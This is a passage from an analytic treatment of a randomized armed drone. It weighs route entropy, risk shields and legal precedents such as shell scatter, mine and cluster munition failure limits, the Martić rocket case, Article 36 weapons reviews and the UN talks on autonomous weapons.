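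Testers can therefore spend much of their effort on the detector instead of the routes. By the zero-failure rule, detecting 29 independent crowds in a row rules out a miss rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence, and detecting 299 rules out a rate of 1% or more. This takes far less work than 30,000 missions, but the test crowds still have to resemble real ones. False alarms only make the route more predictable, so designers can make the detector overcautious. If the system chooses between A and B with equal probability whenever the detector reports a crowd, false alarms over 20% of empty areas would lower the average entropy from 1.46 to 1.37 bits. Dropping route C everywhere would remove the need for a detector, but it would limit the entropy to at most 1 bit on every mission.

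Imperfect sensors also make it harder to design a good random policy. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Savas, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) proves that a machine's maximum entropy is never higher with imperfect sensors than with perfect ones. Finding the best policy is generally intractable when sensors are imperfect, so the paper's method looks for a good policy that may not be the best. The method also constrains only the average reward, so it can't guarantee that the machine stays out of a forbidden area.

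### When every route carries some risk

Suppose that when the drone flies over crowds, it causes harm with probability 0.0005 on route A, 0.001 on B and 0.01 on C. The original mixture of routes then has a risk of 0.00255, above the buyer's limit of 0.002. No route is harmless, so a shield that allows only the safest action would send the drone along A every time.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a gentler method, in which a shield gives the machine a risk budget. If the expected risk of the proposed distribution exceeds the budget, the shield mixes in just enough of the safest action to bring it back within the limit. The guarantee depends on how accurately the machine has learned the risk of each action. For the drone, designers could also skip the shield and choose new probabilities directly.

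| Method | A | B | C | Risk over crowds | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mixture | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.00255 | 1.49 |
| Safest route only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Mixing in route A | 0.634 | 0.220 | 0.146 | 0.0020 | 1.30 |
| New probabilities | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.00195 | 1.43 |

Only the new probabilities meet the buyer's limit, cap and minimum entropy together. Mixing in route A makes A too easy to guess and keeps the old ratio between B and C, although B is much safer than C.

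A limit is harder to enforce when it covers situations that the machine reaches by chance. In an example from Heck and colleagues, a machine arrives at one of two places with equal odds. In each it can act safely or cause certain harm, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. A policy that is harmful in only one place meets the limit, but a policy that is harmful in both exceeds it. At the first place, nobody can tell from the machine's behavior so far which policy it has. If a shield blocks the harmful action there, it interferes with the acceptable policy that is harmful only in that place. If it allows the harmful action in both places, it lets the unacceptable policy through. Heck and colleagues conclude that no shield can always enforce a limit between 0 and 1 without interfering with some acceptable policy.

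A shield can assume either the worst or the best about the choices it doesn't observe. In experiments, shields that assumed the worst allowed no more than classical shields, which block any avoidable risk. Shields that assumed the best blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions and could exceed the risk limit. Designers can also divide the allowed risk in advance, such as by permitting the harmful action with a probability of up to 0.3 in one place and up to 0.7 in another. For a weapon, this has the advantage that an official has to approve the division.

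If every step carries some risk wherever the machine goes, it has no refuge, and Wu, Ong and Xue's theorem implies, under their assumptions, that it will eventually become unsafe with probability 1. A certificate for such a machine has to limit the number of missions.

### When the filter makes the drone predictable over crowds

The filter makes the drone easiest to predict where civilians are present. An enemy can exploit this by gathering a crowd, or by making the detector report one, so that the drone won't use route C. If the enemy has two ambush teams, this raises the drone's chance of being caught from 80% to 100%.

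Predictability can also harm the civilians the filter is meant to protect, since an armed drone shot down over a crowd may fall on people. The original example omits this risk. Suppose two teams ambush some share of crowded missions and always shoot down a drone they catch, and each crash has a 0.1 chance of harming civilians. Removing route C eliminates a 0.002 risk of civilian harm on each crowded mission. But it also raises the chance of being shot down in an ambush by 0.2, which adds a 0.02 risk of civilian harm on each ambushed mission. If ambushes occur on more than 10% of crowded missions, the filter causes more harm than it prevents. With only one team and an even split between A and B, the filter adds no risk, because the team still guesses the route correctly half the time.

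The best remedy is another harmless route. Choosing among three such routes with equal odds would give 1.58 bits of entropy, more than the original mixture. If only one harmless route exists, no method of randomizing can help, and the commander has to choose between a predictable flight, some risk to the crowd, and no flight.

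## Accepted error in conventional weapons as a precedent

Commanders have long accepted some risk to crowds. Armies use shells that scatter and bomblets that sometimes fail to explode, knowing roughly how often they go wrong. Supporters of randomized weapons can argue that if the law permits this kind of chance, it should also permit chance that designers add on purpose.

### How shells scatter

Shells fired at one point with the same settings land in a pattern around it. Circular error probable (CEP) is the radius of the circle around the aim point within which half of them land. Suppose the scatter is the same in every direction and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ along each axis. The chance that a shell lands more than a distance r from the aim point is then

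exp(−r² / 2σ²)

Setting this to ½ gives a CEP of σ√(2 ln 2), or about 1.18σ. In terms of CEP, the chance is

2^−(r/CEP)²

For a CEP of 10 m, it falls quickly with distance:

| Distance from aim point | Chance of landing farther away |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 50% |
| 20 m | 6.25% |
| 30 m | 0.2% |
| 40 m | 0.0015% |

Suppose civilians live all around a target but not within 30 m of it, and any shell that lands more than 30 m away harms someone. Each shell then has a 0.002 chance of harming civilians, the same as the armed drone on a mission over a crowded area. If the only civilian building is instead a house 10 m square, centered 30 m from the aim point, each shell has about a 0.0007 chance of hitting it.

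CEP describes the middle of the pattern but is a poor measure of how often shells land far from the centre. If one guided shell in a hundred has a fault and scatters with a CEP of 500 m, the overall CEP hardly changes, but the chance of landing beyond 30 m rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. The formula also assumes that the gunners have the right coordinates, and an error in them moves the whole pattern.

### Limits on mines that stay live

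Treaties on weapons rarely put a number on random failure. One that does is the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), which lawyers call Amended Protocol II. Its Technical Annex applies to antipersonnel mines that forces deliver from a distance, for example by artillery or aircraft. With some exceptions, it also applies to those that soldiers place by hand outside marked and guarded areas. States must design these mines to meet two limits:

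- No more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- No more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days, thanks to a backup feature that disables it, such as a battery that runs down.

In a field of 10,000 mines, the Technical Annex allows up to 1,000 to miss the 30-day self-destruction deadline and up to 10 to still be live after 120 days. If self-destruction fails in 10% of mines and the backup fails independently, the backup can fail in at most 1% of mines to meet the 120-day limit. The Annex sets no sample size, confidence level or ground conditions for a test. Under the zero-failure rule, showing with 95% confidence that the mines meet the 120-day limit would take a test of 2,995 mines, with none still live after 120 days.

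A minefield that meets these limits can still be unlawful. Forces must direct mines at a military objective, and they may not lay them if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. They must also take all feasible precautions and record where the mines are. The law tolerates some failures, but it requires forces to deal with the mines that remain when the fighting ends. Most states have since banned antipersonnel mines altogether under a separate 1997 treaty.

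### The 1% policy for cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and spreads dozens or hundreds of bomblets over an area. Bomblets that fail to explode, called duds, can kill people decades later. In June 2008 the US Department of Defense adopted a limit on duds. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019), any cluster munition used after 2018 had to leave less than 1% of its bomblets unexploded, and nobody could waive the requirement.

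The department's public announcement, *New Cluster Bomb Policy Aims to Reduce Collateral Damage* (2008), described the standard differently, as 99% of bomblets exploding on contact. A bomblet that destroys itself a few seconds after landing would fail that standard, though it leaves no dud. As with the drone's requirements, the percentage is of little use unless the standard defines exactly which event it counts.

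In November 2017, about a year before the deadline, the department reversed the policy. Commanders could use munitions that exceeded the 1% limit in extreme situations, and the department set no date for replacing them. New purchases still had to meet the limit or have "advanced features" to reduce the danger from duds. The department's reasons included several years of underfunding for replacements.

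The United States decided in July 2023 to send cluster munitions to Ukraine, although more than two-thirds of NATO members had banned them (Miller, Copp and Baldor, *White House defends giving cluster bombs to Ukraine*, 2023). *NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*, by the mine-clearing organization Norwegian People's Aid, puts the failure rate of two older American bomblets, the M42 and M46, at 20% or more, which is at least twenty times the 2008 limit.

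The Convention on Cluster Munitions, which governments agreed in 2008, bans these weapons. It exempts some munitions based on design features, such as the ability to detect and engage a single target, rather than a measured failure rate. Its members thus rejected the idea of an acceptable dud rate. By September 2026 it had 124 member countries, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026). The United States, Russia and China never signed. The United States set an acceptable dud rate but then allowed itself exceptions.

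### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

During negotiations on the ban on cluster munitions, some governments wanted to exempt bomblets that failed less than 1% of the time. Their best example was the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct device that should set it off if its main fuze fails. In *M85* (2007), King, Dullum and Østern compared its performance in tests and in war.

| Where | Failure rate | Basis |
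|---|---|---|
| British planning figure, Iraq, 2003 | 0.74% | Acceptance tests |
| Norwegian tests, 2006 | 1.11% | 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets |
| Same tests, strongest propellant charge | 1.47% | Part of the same sample |
| Southern Iraq, 2003 | 4–8% | A bomb disposal expert's recollection |
| South Lebanon, 2006 | 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% | Detailed surveys of three sites |

British forces fired 102,802 of these bomblets in Iraq. They would have left about 760 duds at the planning figure, but at a dud rate of 4–8% they left between 4,000 and 8,000.

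The Lebanese figures are the better evidence, but they have a sampling problem. Researchers could survey only sites that someone had reported, and people report sites where they find duds. Each artillery shell carried 49 bomblets. If the true failure rate were 1.11%, about 58% of shells would leave no duds, and the average rate among the rest would be about 2.6%. Leaving out the shells that left no duds therefore can't explain rates near 10%. The clearance authorities also chose which sites to clear by location, not by how many duds they expected.

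Other choices lowered the estimates. King and colleagues left out duds from shells that failed to open properly, including 43 duds from three shells at one site. Conditions in Lebanon were also fairly good for the M85, with mostly hard ground and professional gun crews who were not under enemy artillery fire.

The Norwegian tests were large and careful, with a sampling error of only about 0.1 percentage points, but they were misleading because they covered a narrow set of conditions. The bomblets fell on hard gravel, where the main fuze works well, so the self-destruct device was needed only 35 times. It failed nine of those times, or about a quarter. If soft ground stopped the main fuze in 10% of bomblets, a device with that failure rate would leave about 2.6% of all bomblets as duds, on top of the 1% or so that never armed. Testers could have learned more by disabling the main fuze and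 testing the device directly, much as the drone's testers can order it to fly route C.

The guns mattered too. A stronger charge makes a shell spin faster, which damages more bomblets. The Norwegian guns fired shells at up to 791 meters per second, while the longer-barreled guns used by Britain and Israel could reach 930.

Some of the low figures came from choices about what to count and what to average. Some sources gave the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which counted only duds that had armed. But when Norwegian researchers put 93 unarmed M85 duds in a cement mixer to imitate rough handling, 18 exploded. The British defence ministry combined a 2.3% failure rate from a 2005 trial with 0.74% from acceptance tests and reported 1.9%, an average that describes neither set of conditions.

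In *NOTICE OF RE RELEASE*, Norwegian People's Aid rejects claims that any bomblet can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. It adds that even a 1% failure rate among the bomblets fired into South Lebanon in 2006 would have left roughly 40,000 duds.

Like a dud rate, the drone's 0.01 chance of harm on route C comes from trials in chosen conditions, so it could be wrong in the same way. If that estimate were ten times too low, as the British planning figure for the M85 probably was, the risk over crowds would be 0.02 instead of 0.002.

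### The rockets fired at Zagreb

Some weapons scatter so widely that firing them at a city is a crime. In June 2007 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Milan Martić, the wartime president of a breakaway Serb republic in Croatia, of crimes that included ordering rocket attacks on Zagreb on May 2 and 3, 1995. The attacks killed seven people and injured 214.

The weapon was the M-87 Orkan, an unguided rocket. Martić's forces fired it from 47 to 51 km away, about the limit of its range, where its error was roughly 1,000 m in any direction. Each warhead released 288 bomblets over about two hectares.

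Martić's lawyers pointed out that there were military targets in Zagreb, including the defense ministry and the airport. The judges held that this was irrelevant because the rocket, fired from that distance, could not hit a specific target. A rough calculation supports them. The ministry complex measured about 300 by 400 m. If the rocket's CEP was 500 m, only about one in ten rockets aimed at its center would have landed inside it, and the rest would have hit the surrounding city.

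Because the weapon was indiscriminate and Martić knew its effects, the judges inferred that he had deliberately attacked civilians. The appeals judges upheld these convictions in 2008. Neither court set a maximum lawful scatter. The trial judges relied on the combination of the weapon, the range and the dense population, so the same rocket might be lawful against tanks in a desert. In a later case against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the trial judges used a 200-meter margin of error for artillery, which the appeals judges unanimously rejected.

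For a randomized weapon, what commanders know may matter more than the distances. If the drone's certificate includes its behavior distribution, commanders know in advance what the drone may do and how often, so they could not later claim that an approved but dangerous action had surprised them.

### Mines and bombs with unpredictable timing

Scatter and duds are unwanted, so a closer precedent would be a weapon made unpredictable on purpose. The best examples involve timing. Since the Second World War, some naval mines have had ship counters, which let a set number of ships pass before the mine explodes. A minesweeper's crew can cross such a mine several times and wrongly conclude that the channel is clear. Bombers in the same war dropped bombs with long-delay fuzes. In one British design, acetone slowly dissolved a celluloid disc that held back the striker. By mixing delays of hours and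 days, an air force could keep repair crews away from a target long after a raid.

These weapons don't follow a stochastic policy, because someone sets each counter or picks each disc beforehand. The acetone also worked faster in warm weather, but that variation was incidental. But if a minelayer drew lots to set the counters, the enemy would face the same uncertainty as with a machine that drew the lots itself.

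A random count doesn't necessarily put more civilians at risk. Suppose one passing ship in five is a merchant vessel, in random order. A mine without a counter hits the first ship, which has a 20% chance of being a merchant vessel. A mine with a count drawn at random from 1 to 10 hits a later ship, on average, but the chance is still 20%. The risk rises if minesweepers go first and merchant ships follow because they mistakenly think the channel is safe, as the counter is meant to make them think.

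The law on these devices has little to do with randomness. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine contact mines, which predates ship counters, requires drifting mines to become harmless within an hour after the minelayer loses control of them, and requires every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping. Amended Protocol II excludes anti-ship mines at sea. It restricts but does not ban hand-placed devices that go off "automatically after a lapse of time". The general rules on attacks cover bombs dropped from aircraft with delay fuzes.

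No treaty rule or well-known judgment appears to address random timing itself. The long use of these weapons suggests that governments did not consider unpredictable timing unlawful in itself. But the lack of a rule is weak evidence, because it may only mean that nobody brought the question to a court.

### The argument from precedent

The argument for tolerating deliberate randomness has three premises and a conclusion:

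1. The law lets forces use weapons that miss or fail at random, even when they know that some rounds will probably hurt civilians.
2. It does so because the expected harm is small enough in relation to the military advantage. Where the chance comes from doesn't matter.
3. A machine that acts at random on purpose can carry the same risk, or less.
4. The law should therefore tolerate such a machine to the same extent.

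Artillery and Amended Protocol II show that the law tolerates random error, but only with conditions. Martić went to prison for using a weapon that scattered too widely for its surroundings, and many states stopped tolerating cluster munitions after seeing the results of their use.

A randomized machine can also be as safe as an ordinary weapon. In the examples above, the drone over a crowd has a 0.002 chance of harming civilians per mission, and the shell with a 10 m CEP has the same chance per shell. But a battery that fires 50 shells at the target has about a 9% chance of hurting someone, so a fair comparison has to cover whole operations that achieve the same military result.

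Most of the disagreement is about whether the source of the randomness matters. A 0.002 risk is equally dangerous to people on the ground whether it comes from wind or from a random number generator. But lawyers also judge the decisions of the people who use a weapon, and those decisions differ in several ways between the two cases.

### Chance that someone could have avoided

Gunners would eliminate scatter if they could, whereas the drone's designers included route C on purpose. Harm seems easier to excuse when nobody could have prevented it than when it results from a setting the designers chose.

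But much scatter is also a choice. Suppose a gun's CEP is 10 m at one distance and 20 m at twice that distance. A commander who fires from the greater distance to protect the gun crew raises the chance that a shell lands more than 30 m from the aim point from 0.2% to 21%. Armies make such trades regularly, and buyers make a similar one when they choose a cheap unguided shell over an accurate one. Designers of cluster munitions even spread the bomblets on purpose.

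The drone's owners are making the same kind of tradeoff, so the fact that they chose the randomness doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. They still have to show that it gains them something. When route C passes over crowds, using it helps against two ambush teams but not against one. Against one team, the owners would be exposing civilians for no benefit, and artillery offers no precedent for that.

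### Chance around a chosen point

Scatter is densest around a point a person picked and thins out quickly with distance, so an officer who has studied the area around the target has considered nearly everyone at risk. But the drone's routes may be many kilometers apart, and people under route C are in danger even if they live far from anything the officer wants to attack.

The drone's supporters can reply that a person approved the routes too. A list of three routes is in one respect easier to check than a bell curve of weapon errors, which gives even very large misses some probability. A drone that is working as designed has no chance of taking a fourth route.

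This reply is convincing for three routes, but much weaker for a learned policy that covers thousands of situations with several possible actions in each. No officer could inspect them all, so approval would depend on a model or a shield instead of on anyone's knowledge of the places at risk.

### Error and the choice of target

A shell that misses its target may hit a house that nobody chose to attack. A machine that draws its target at random selects what to attack, and circular error probable (CEP), a measure of a weapon's accuracy, has no bearing on that selection. A rule that excuses narrowly missing the intended target therefore doesn't imply that a commander may leave the choice of target to chance.

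This difference doesn't affect the drone in the running example, which chooses only its route at random. If it also chose at random which of two radar stations to attack, the precedent would cover the scatter of its weapons around each station but not the choice between them. A commander who may lawfully attack either station may arguably also choose between them at random, but only if both attacks would be lawful when the drone carries them out. The commander would have to establish that without relying on the precedent.

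### A draw that someone can still stop

Gunners learn where a shell has gone only when it lands, but the drone's software selects the route before takeoff, while someone can still cancel the mission. Once it has drawn route C, which passes over a crowd, the risk is 0.01 instead of 0.002. The law's tolerance of scatter covers the risk that remains when gunners fire, after which nobody can reduce it. By that standard, 0.01 is the figure to compare with a shell's risk. For a shell with a CEP of 10 m, the increase from 0.002 to 0.01 would be like moving the nearest civilians from 30 m to 26 m from the aim point.

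The reply is that randomization works only if people accept whichever route is drawn. If a commander canceled every flight on route C, the drone would in effect have only two routes, and an enemy who kept watching would notice. On this view, the decision that matters is approving the mixture of routes, and 0.002 is the right figure for it.

That would justify refusing to cancel a flight only if a risk of 0.01 was acceptable. In that case, the commander could lawfully have ordered route C directly, and drawing it at random needs no separate justification. Otherwise, the low odds of drawing C don't make the flight acceptable once the drone has drawn it and someone can still stop it.

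## Legal review of a weapon that acts at random

Precedents from artillery and mines may help a lawyer defend the armed drone, but they can't replace a review of the drone itself. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires any state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States and Türkiye have not joined the treaty, though the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

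### What the reviewer decides

The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use. A state does not have to foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. The reviewer can approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with restrictions, such as a ban on flights over towns.

Apart from weapons that a specific treaty bans, the main grounds for rejection are that a weapon causes unnecessary suffering or is indiscriminate. Randomness mostly raises the second issue. Article 51(4) of the same treaty prohibits three kinds of attack:

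- attacks that nobody directs at a specific military objective
- attacks with a weapon that cannot be directed at one
- attacks with a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the treaty requires

A weapon that can only be used for indiscriminate attacks is unlawful everywhere. More often, a weapon's lawfulness depends on where it is used, as it did with the rockets fired at Zagreb.

The drone's random choice of route does not stop its operators from aiming its weapons at a military objective. Its effects are also limited, because while the drone works as designed, only people near routes A, B and C are exposed to it, and the only danger is on route C over a crowd. The treaty sets no maximum probability of harm, so the reviewer has to judge whether that danger is acceptable. The average of 0.0001 is the wrong figure for this, because "some or all circumstances" includes crowded missions,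 where the risk is 0.002, and crowded missions on which the drone has drawn route C, where the risk is 0.01.

The reviewer can't leave out the flight to the patrol area, because Article 36 covers every rule that binds the state, including the duty in Article 57 to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. That duty applies even if, as lawyers could argue, the flight isn't an attack and Article 51(4) therefore does not cover harm on the way.

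An action that is unlawful in itself is still unlawful if the weapon rarely takes it. Suppose the drone's policy included releasing a bomb at a random point in the patrol area on one mission in a thousand, to confuse the enemy. Every such release would be an attack with no specific target. A bomb rack that released by accident at the same rate would be just as dangerous, and a reviewer might reject it too, but on grounds of reliability. With the deliberate release, the state would have planned an unlawful attack, even though chance decided when it happened.

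### Two meanings of "unpredictable"

A weapon can be unpredictable in its actions, meaning nobody knows what it will do next. It can also be unpredictable in its effects, meaning nobody knows the range of harm it may cause or the odds of each outcome. Neither implies the other, as four versions of the drone show.

| Drone | Next route known? | Range and odds of effects known? |
|---|---|---|
| Always flies A, thoroughly tested | Yes | Yes |
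| Draws A, B or C with known odds, thoroughly tested | No | Yes |
| Always flies A with a new warhead that nobody has tested | Yes | No |
| Draws routes with odds it learned by itself, in untested conditions | No | No |

Article 51(4) concerns the effects of an attack. Knowing that the drone with the untested warhead will fly route A could help an enemy ambush it, but doesn't tell a commander whom the warhead will hurt. The commander of the randomized drone can better predict whom it will hurt, even without knowing the route until the draw.

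A reviewer may know a weapon's effects only in part. If the reviewer knows the drone's three routes and the danger of each, but not the odds of each route being chosen, they know only that the risk over crowds is between zero and 0.01. That is enough to approve the drone if a risk of 0.01 is acceptable. But if the 0.01 is itself a guess, perhaps because testers flew the drone only over dummies that stood still, knowing the exact odds of each route does little to make the effects predictable.

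### What the ICRC wants to ban

In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the laws of war, recommended that states expressly ban unpredictable autonomous weapons. The ban would cover those designed or used so that their effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained".

This recommendation is about a weapon's effects. The ICRC described autonomous weapons in general as ones whose user does not know exactly what they will strike, or when and where. It wanted to restrict many of these weapons rather than ban them all, so it can't have meant to ban a weapon just because its user doesn't know its next action. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also focuses on effects. It supports a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and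 limited", and links this ban to the existing one on indiscriminate weapons.

On that reading, the proposed ban does not cover the drone in conditions to which its tests apply. It would cover the drone at the festival, where conditions were untested and nobody knows that route C always harms someone. Restricting the drone to tested conditions would deal with this, provided that commanders can recognize those conditions.

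The best argument for a stricter reading rests on the word "explained". If route C leads to a death in a market, engineers can explain why C was on the list and why it had a probability of 0.2, but the only reason it was flown that morning instead of A is the random draw. A bereaved family might reasonably find this inadequate. But the ICRC asked for an explanation of effects, which the engineers can give. Gunners can't say why a particular shell landed to the left of its target either.

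### What belongs in the review file

Alan Backstrom, an engineer, and Ian Henderson, a military lawyer, argued in a 2012 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that lawyers, engineers and operators must review complex weapons together. Developers need to know the legal rules that apply to the weapon. Lawyers need to know how forces will use it, so that they can turn its technical limits into operating instructions. A lawyer reviewing a randomized weapon therefore needs to know more than that "the system varies its route".

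Damian Copeland's functional approach, set out in a 2024 book, helps organize the file. Copeland asks whether a machine can perform each function it takes over from people as the law requires. The drone takes over at least two, detecting crowds and choosing a route. A sensible check for the second is whether a human planner could lawfully have ordered each route in the same conditions. If a planner could not order route C when it passes over a crowd, the software shouldn't be able to draw it then.

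| The reviewer needs | For the drone | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The support | Routes A, B and C, and no others | Each action has to be lawful where the drone may take it |
| The probabilities | 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, after any filter | They determine how often people face each risk |
| Conditional risks | 0.002 over crowds, 0.01 once it has drawn C there | The average hides the worst circumstances |
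| Test evidence | Number of trials, conditions, confidence level and untested cases | An estimate may not hold in combat |
| Permitted conditions | Where, when and against what enemy forces may use it, and how many missions they may fly | Approval covers only these conditions |
| Authority to change | Who may alter the probabilities, software, seeds and crowd detector | Otherwise forces may fly a drone that nobody reviewed |

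Seeds are in the last row because of the fleet-wide risk when drones share one.

When a learned policy faces too many situations to check one by one, the legal reviewer could approve a shield, the upper limits it enforces, and the evidence that it works. The reviewer would then be relying on the engineers' model, and should examine the model's assumptions in the file more closely than its results.

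It can also be unclear which equipment belongs in the file. In September 2026, a UN expert group characterized a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that earlier drafts required the parts to be functionally integrated. This excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. Sari argues that under the looser wording, sensors merely capable of feeding data to an autonomous weapon might need an Article 36 review, and the relevant combination might change from one attack to the next. For the drone, the reviewer should at least include the source of its crowd data and the computer that sends it new route probabilities, since a fault in either can put the drone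 over a crowd.

Concrete cases make the permitted conditions easier to write. According to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), the UN Institute for Disarmament Research has prepared scenarios of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air, with legal questions for each. A reviewer could work through these scenarios once for every route the weapon could randomly choose.

Few states publish their weapons reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether any reviewer has yet seen a file like this.

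### When a change needs a new review

The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews says states should also review modified weapons, including those that passed an earlier review. The United States requires new testing when a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. Neither specifies how much a weapon's probabilities must change before a new review or test is needed.

The UN expert group has tried to define which changes to a weapon require legal review. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft that is now out of date, states should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted to delete "significant" because states could interpret it too permissively. In September 2026 the group's chair used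 "material" throughout a later draft, saying that words like "substantially" were ambiguous, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). "Material" isn't much clearer. Without any qualifier, though, a commander would need a legal review even to change a drone's probability of taking route A from 50% to 49%.

Like a certifier, a reviewer can approve a range of probabilities in advance, which avoids the argument over adjectives. For example, the approval might allow only routes A, B and C, cap the probability of choosing C at 0.2, require the crowd detector that was tested, and limit missions over crowds to 5% of the total.

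| Change | Effect on risk | New review? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B move to 0.4 each | None, since both are harmless | No |
| C falls to 0.1 | Risk over crowds halves to 0.001 | No |
| C rises to 0.3 | Risk over crowds rises to 0.003 | Yes |
| Designers add route D | Unknown until tested | Yes |
| A new detector, same probabilities | Unknown until tested | Yes |
| A new region, with 20% of missions over crowds | Average rises to 0.0004, risk over crowds stays at 0.002 | Yes |

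In the last case, nobody has modified the drone, so a rule that covers only modifications would not apply. The approval therefore has to record the conditions of use.

Each new version must always be compared with the version the lawyers reviewed, not the previous one. A relative rise of 5% in the probability of C may look trivial, but nine such rises take it from 0.2 to 0.31. Model updates need the same comparison. Engineers who retrain a learned policy have no reason to assume that its old probabilities still hold in situations they didn't mean to change, so they should measure the new distribution before anyone decides that the update is minor.

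A drone that adjusted its own probabilities in flight would be harder to approve, because the version reviewed might be in use for only minutes. In the December draft, the expert group proposed that a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. Rewriting the list the drone draws from could change a parameter, although drawing at random from a fixed list does not. Türkiye told the group on September 4 that it understood the final wording to allow autonomous functions, including navigation, within limits a person has already authorized, according to an unofficial United Nations transcript. If other states agree, the drone could adjust its own route probabilities as long as it stayed within approved limits, such as the cap on C. The reviewer would then have to test the mechanism that keeps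 the drone within those limits.

### Predictability in the UN talks

The expert group worked under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty to which Amended Protocol II on mines belongs. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. Over about eighteen months, some of its drafts included predictability and others omitted it.

In early 2025 the draft listed predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and Article 36 (2025), a campaign group named after the treaty article, counted them among the core elements of human control. The December version omitted them. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that some participants in later consultations asked for them back, and that one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems. By July 2026 the draft included the terms again, as requirements for the operation and functioning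 of autonomous weapons. On September 3 the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not see them as agreed terms in the law of war, and added an explanation of what each required.

Despite this explanation, the group adopted its final report on September 4 without any reference to the four terms, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening the text. The report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The chair described the report's safety measures as resting on this requirement when he presented it a week later, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The drone's file would meet much of this requirement, since it gives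 the odds of harm for each circumstance.

The deleted language was potentially stricter. The ICRC had understood the July draft to require that the functions of identifying, selecting and engaging targets be "adequately predictable and reliable". Route choice is not one of those functions, so the drone would probably have passed. A drone that chose at random between two radar stations might have failed, if "predictable" meant that someone could know in advance which one it would attack.

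A majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol, but the CCW's review conference ended on November 21, 2026 with an agreement only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of "prohibitions and restrictions", and that both were removed from the text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to Russian and American opposition.

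The conference therefore produced no new rule on predictability or reliability, and reviewers still have to rely on Articles 36 and 51(4) or on their own state's policy. If predictability returns to the text, delegates will need to specify whether a weapon's effects or its next action must be predictable. A ban on weapons whose next action is unpredictable would rule out the drone even if all three of its routes were harmless, while a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects would leave the reviewer to decide whether the drone is covered.

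## Random choice of target and timing under the duty of precautions

A weapon that passes its legal review can still be used in an unlawful attack. The people who plan each attack have their own duties, most of them in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. These duties are harder to meet if the armed drone picks its target or time of attack at random, and not just its route.

### The duties in Article 57

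Besides taking constant care to spare civilians, attackers must:

- do everything feasible to verify that each target is a military objective
- take all feasible precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack, to avoid civilian harm or at least minimize it
- refrain from any attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated, a test called proportionality
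- cancel or suspend an attack once it is clear that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the harm would be excessive
- give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit
- when several objectives offer a similar military advantage, attack the one expected to endanger civilians least

The last of these duties is in Article 57(3). CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defense center, notes that the duty of constant care generally requires more care as the risk to civilians grows.

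Article 57 doesn't define "feasible". Amended Protocol II, the treaty on mines, defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. When they ratified Additional Protocol I, several states, including the United Kingdom and Germany, declared that they understood the word in nearly the same way. A commander may therefore reject a precaution that would ruin the mission. But for mines, the circumstances also include whether alternatives are available, and the operators of a randomized drone usually have an alternative, because they can load different probabilities.

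No treaty provision appears to deal with choosing a target at random. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) is about weapons that strike whatever matches a general target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of tank. Applying Article 57 to a random choice therefore means extending general rules to a case they don't mention.

### A coin flip between two depots

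Suppose a commander needs to destroy one of two fuel depots of equal military value. Attacking the east depot is expected to cause 0.1 civilian casualties, and attacking the west depot is expected to cause 2. If the drone chooses by coin flip, the expected number is 1.05 per attack. Over twenty such attacks, the expected total is 21, compared with 2 if the drone always attacked the east depot.

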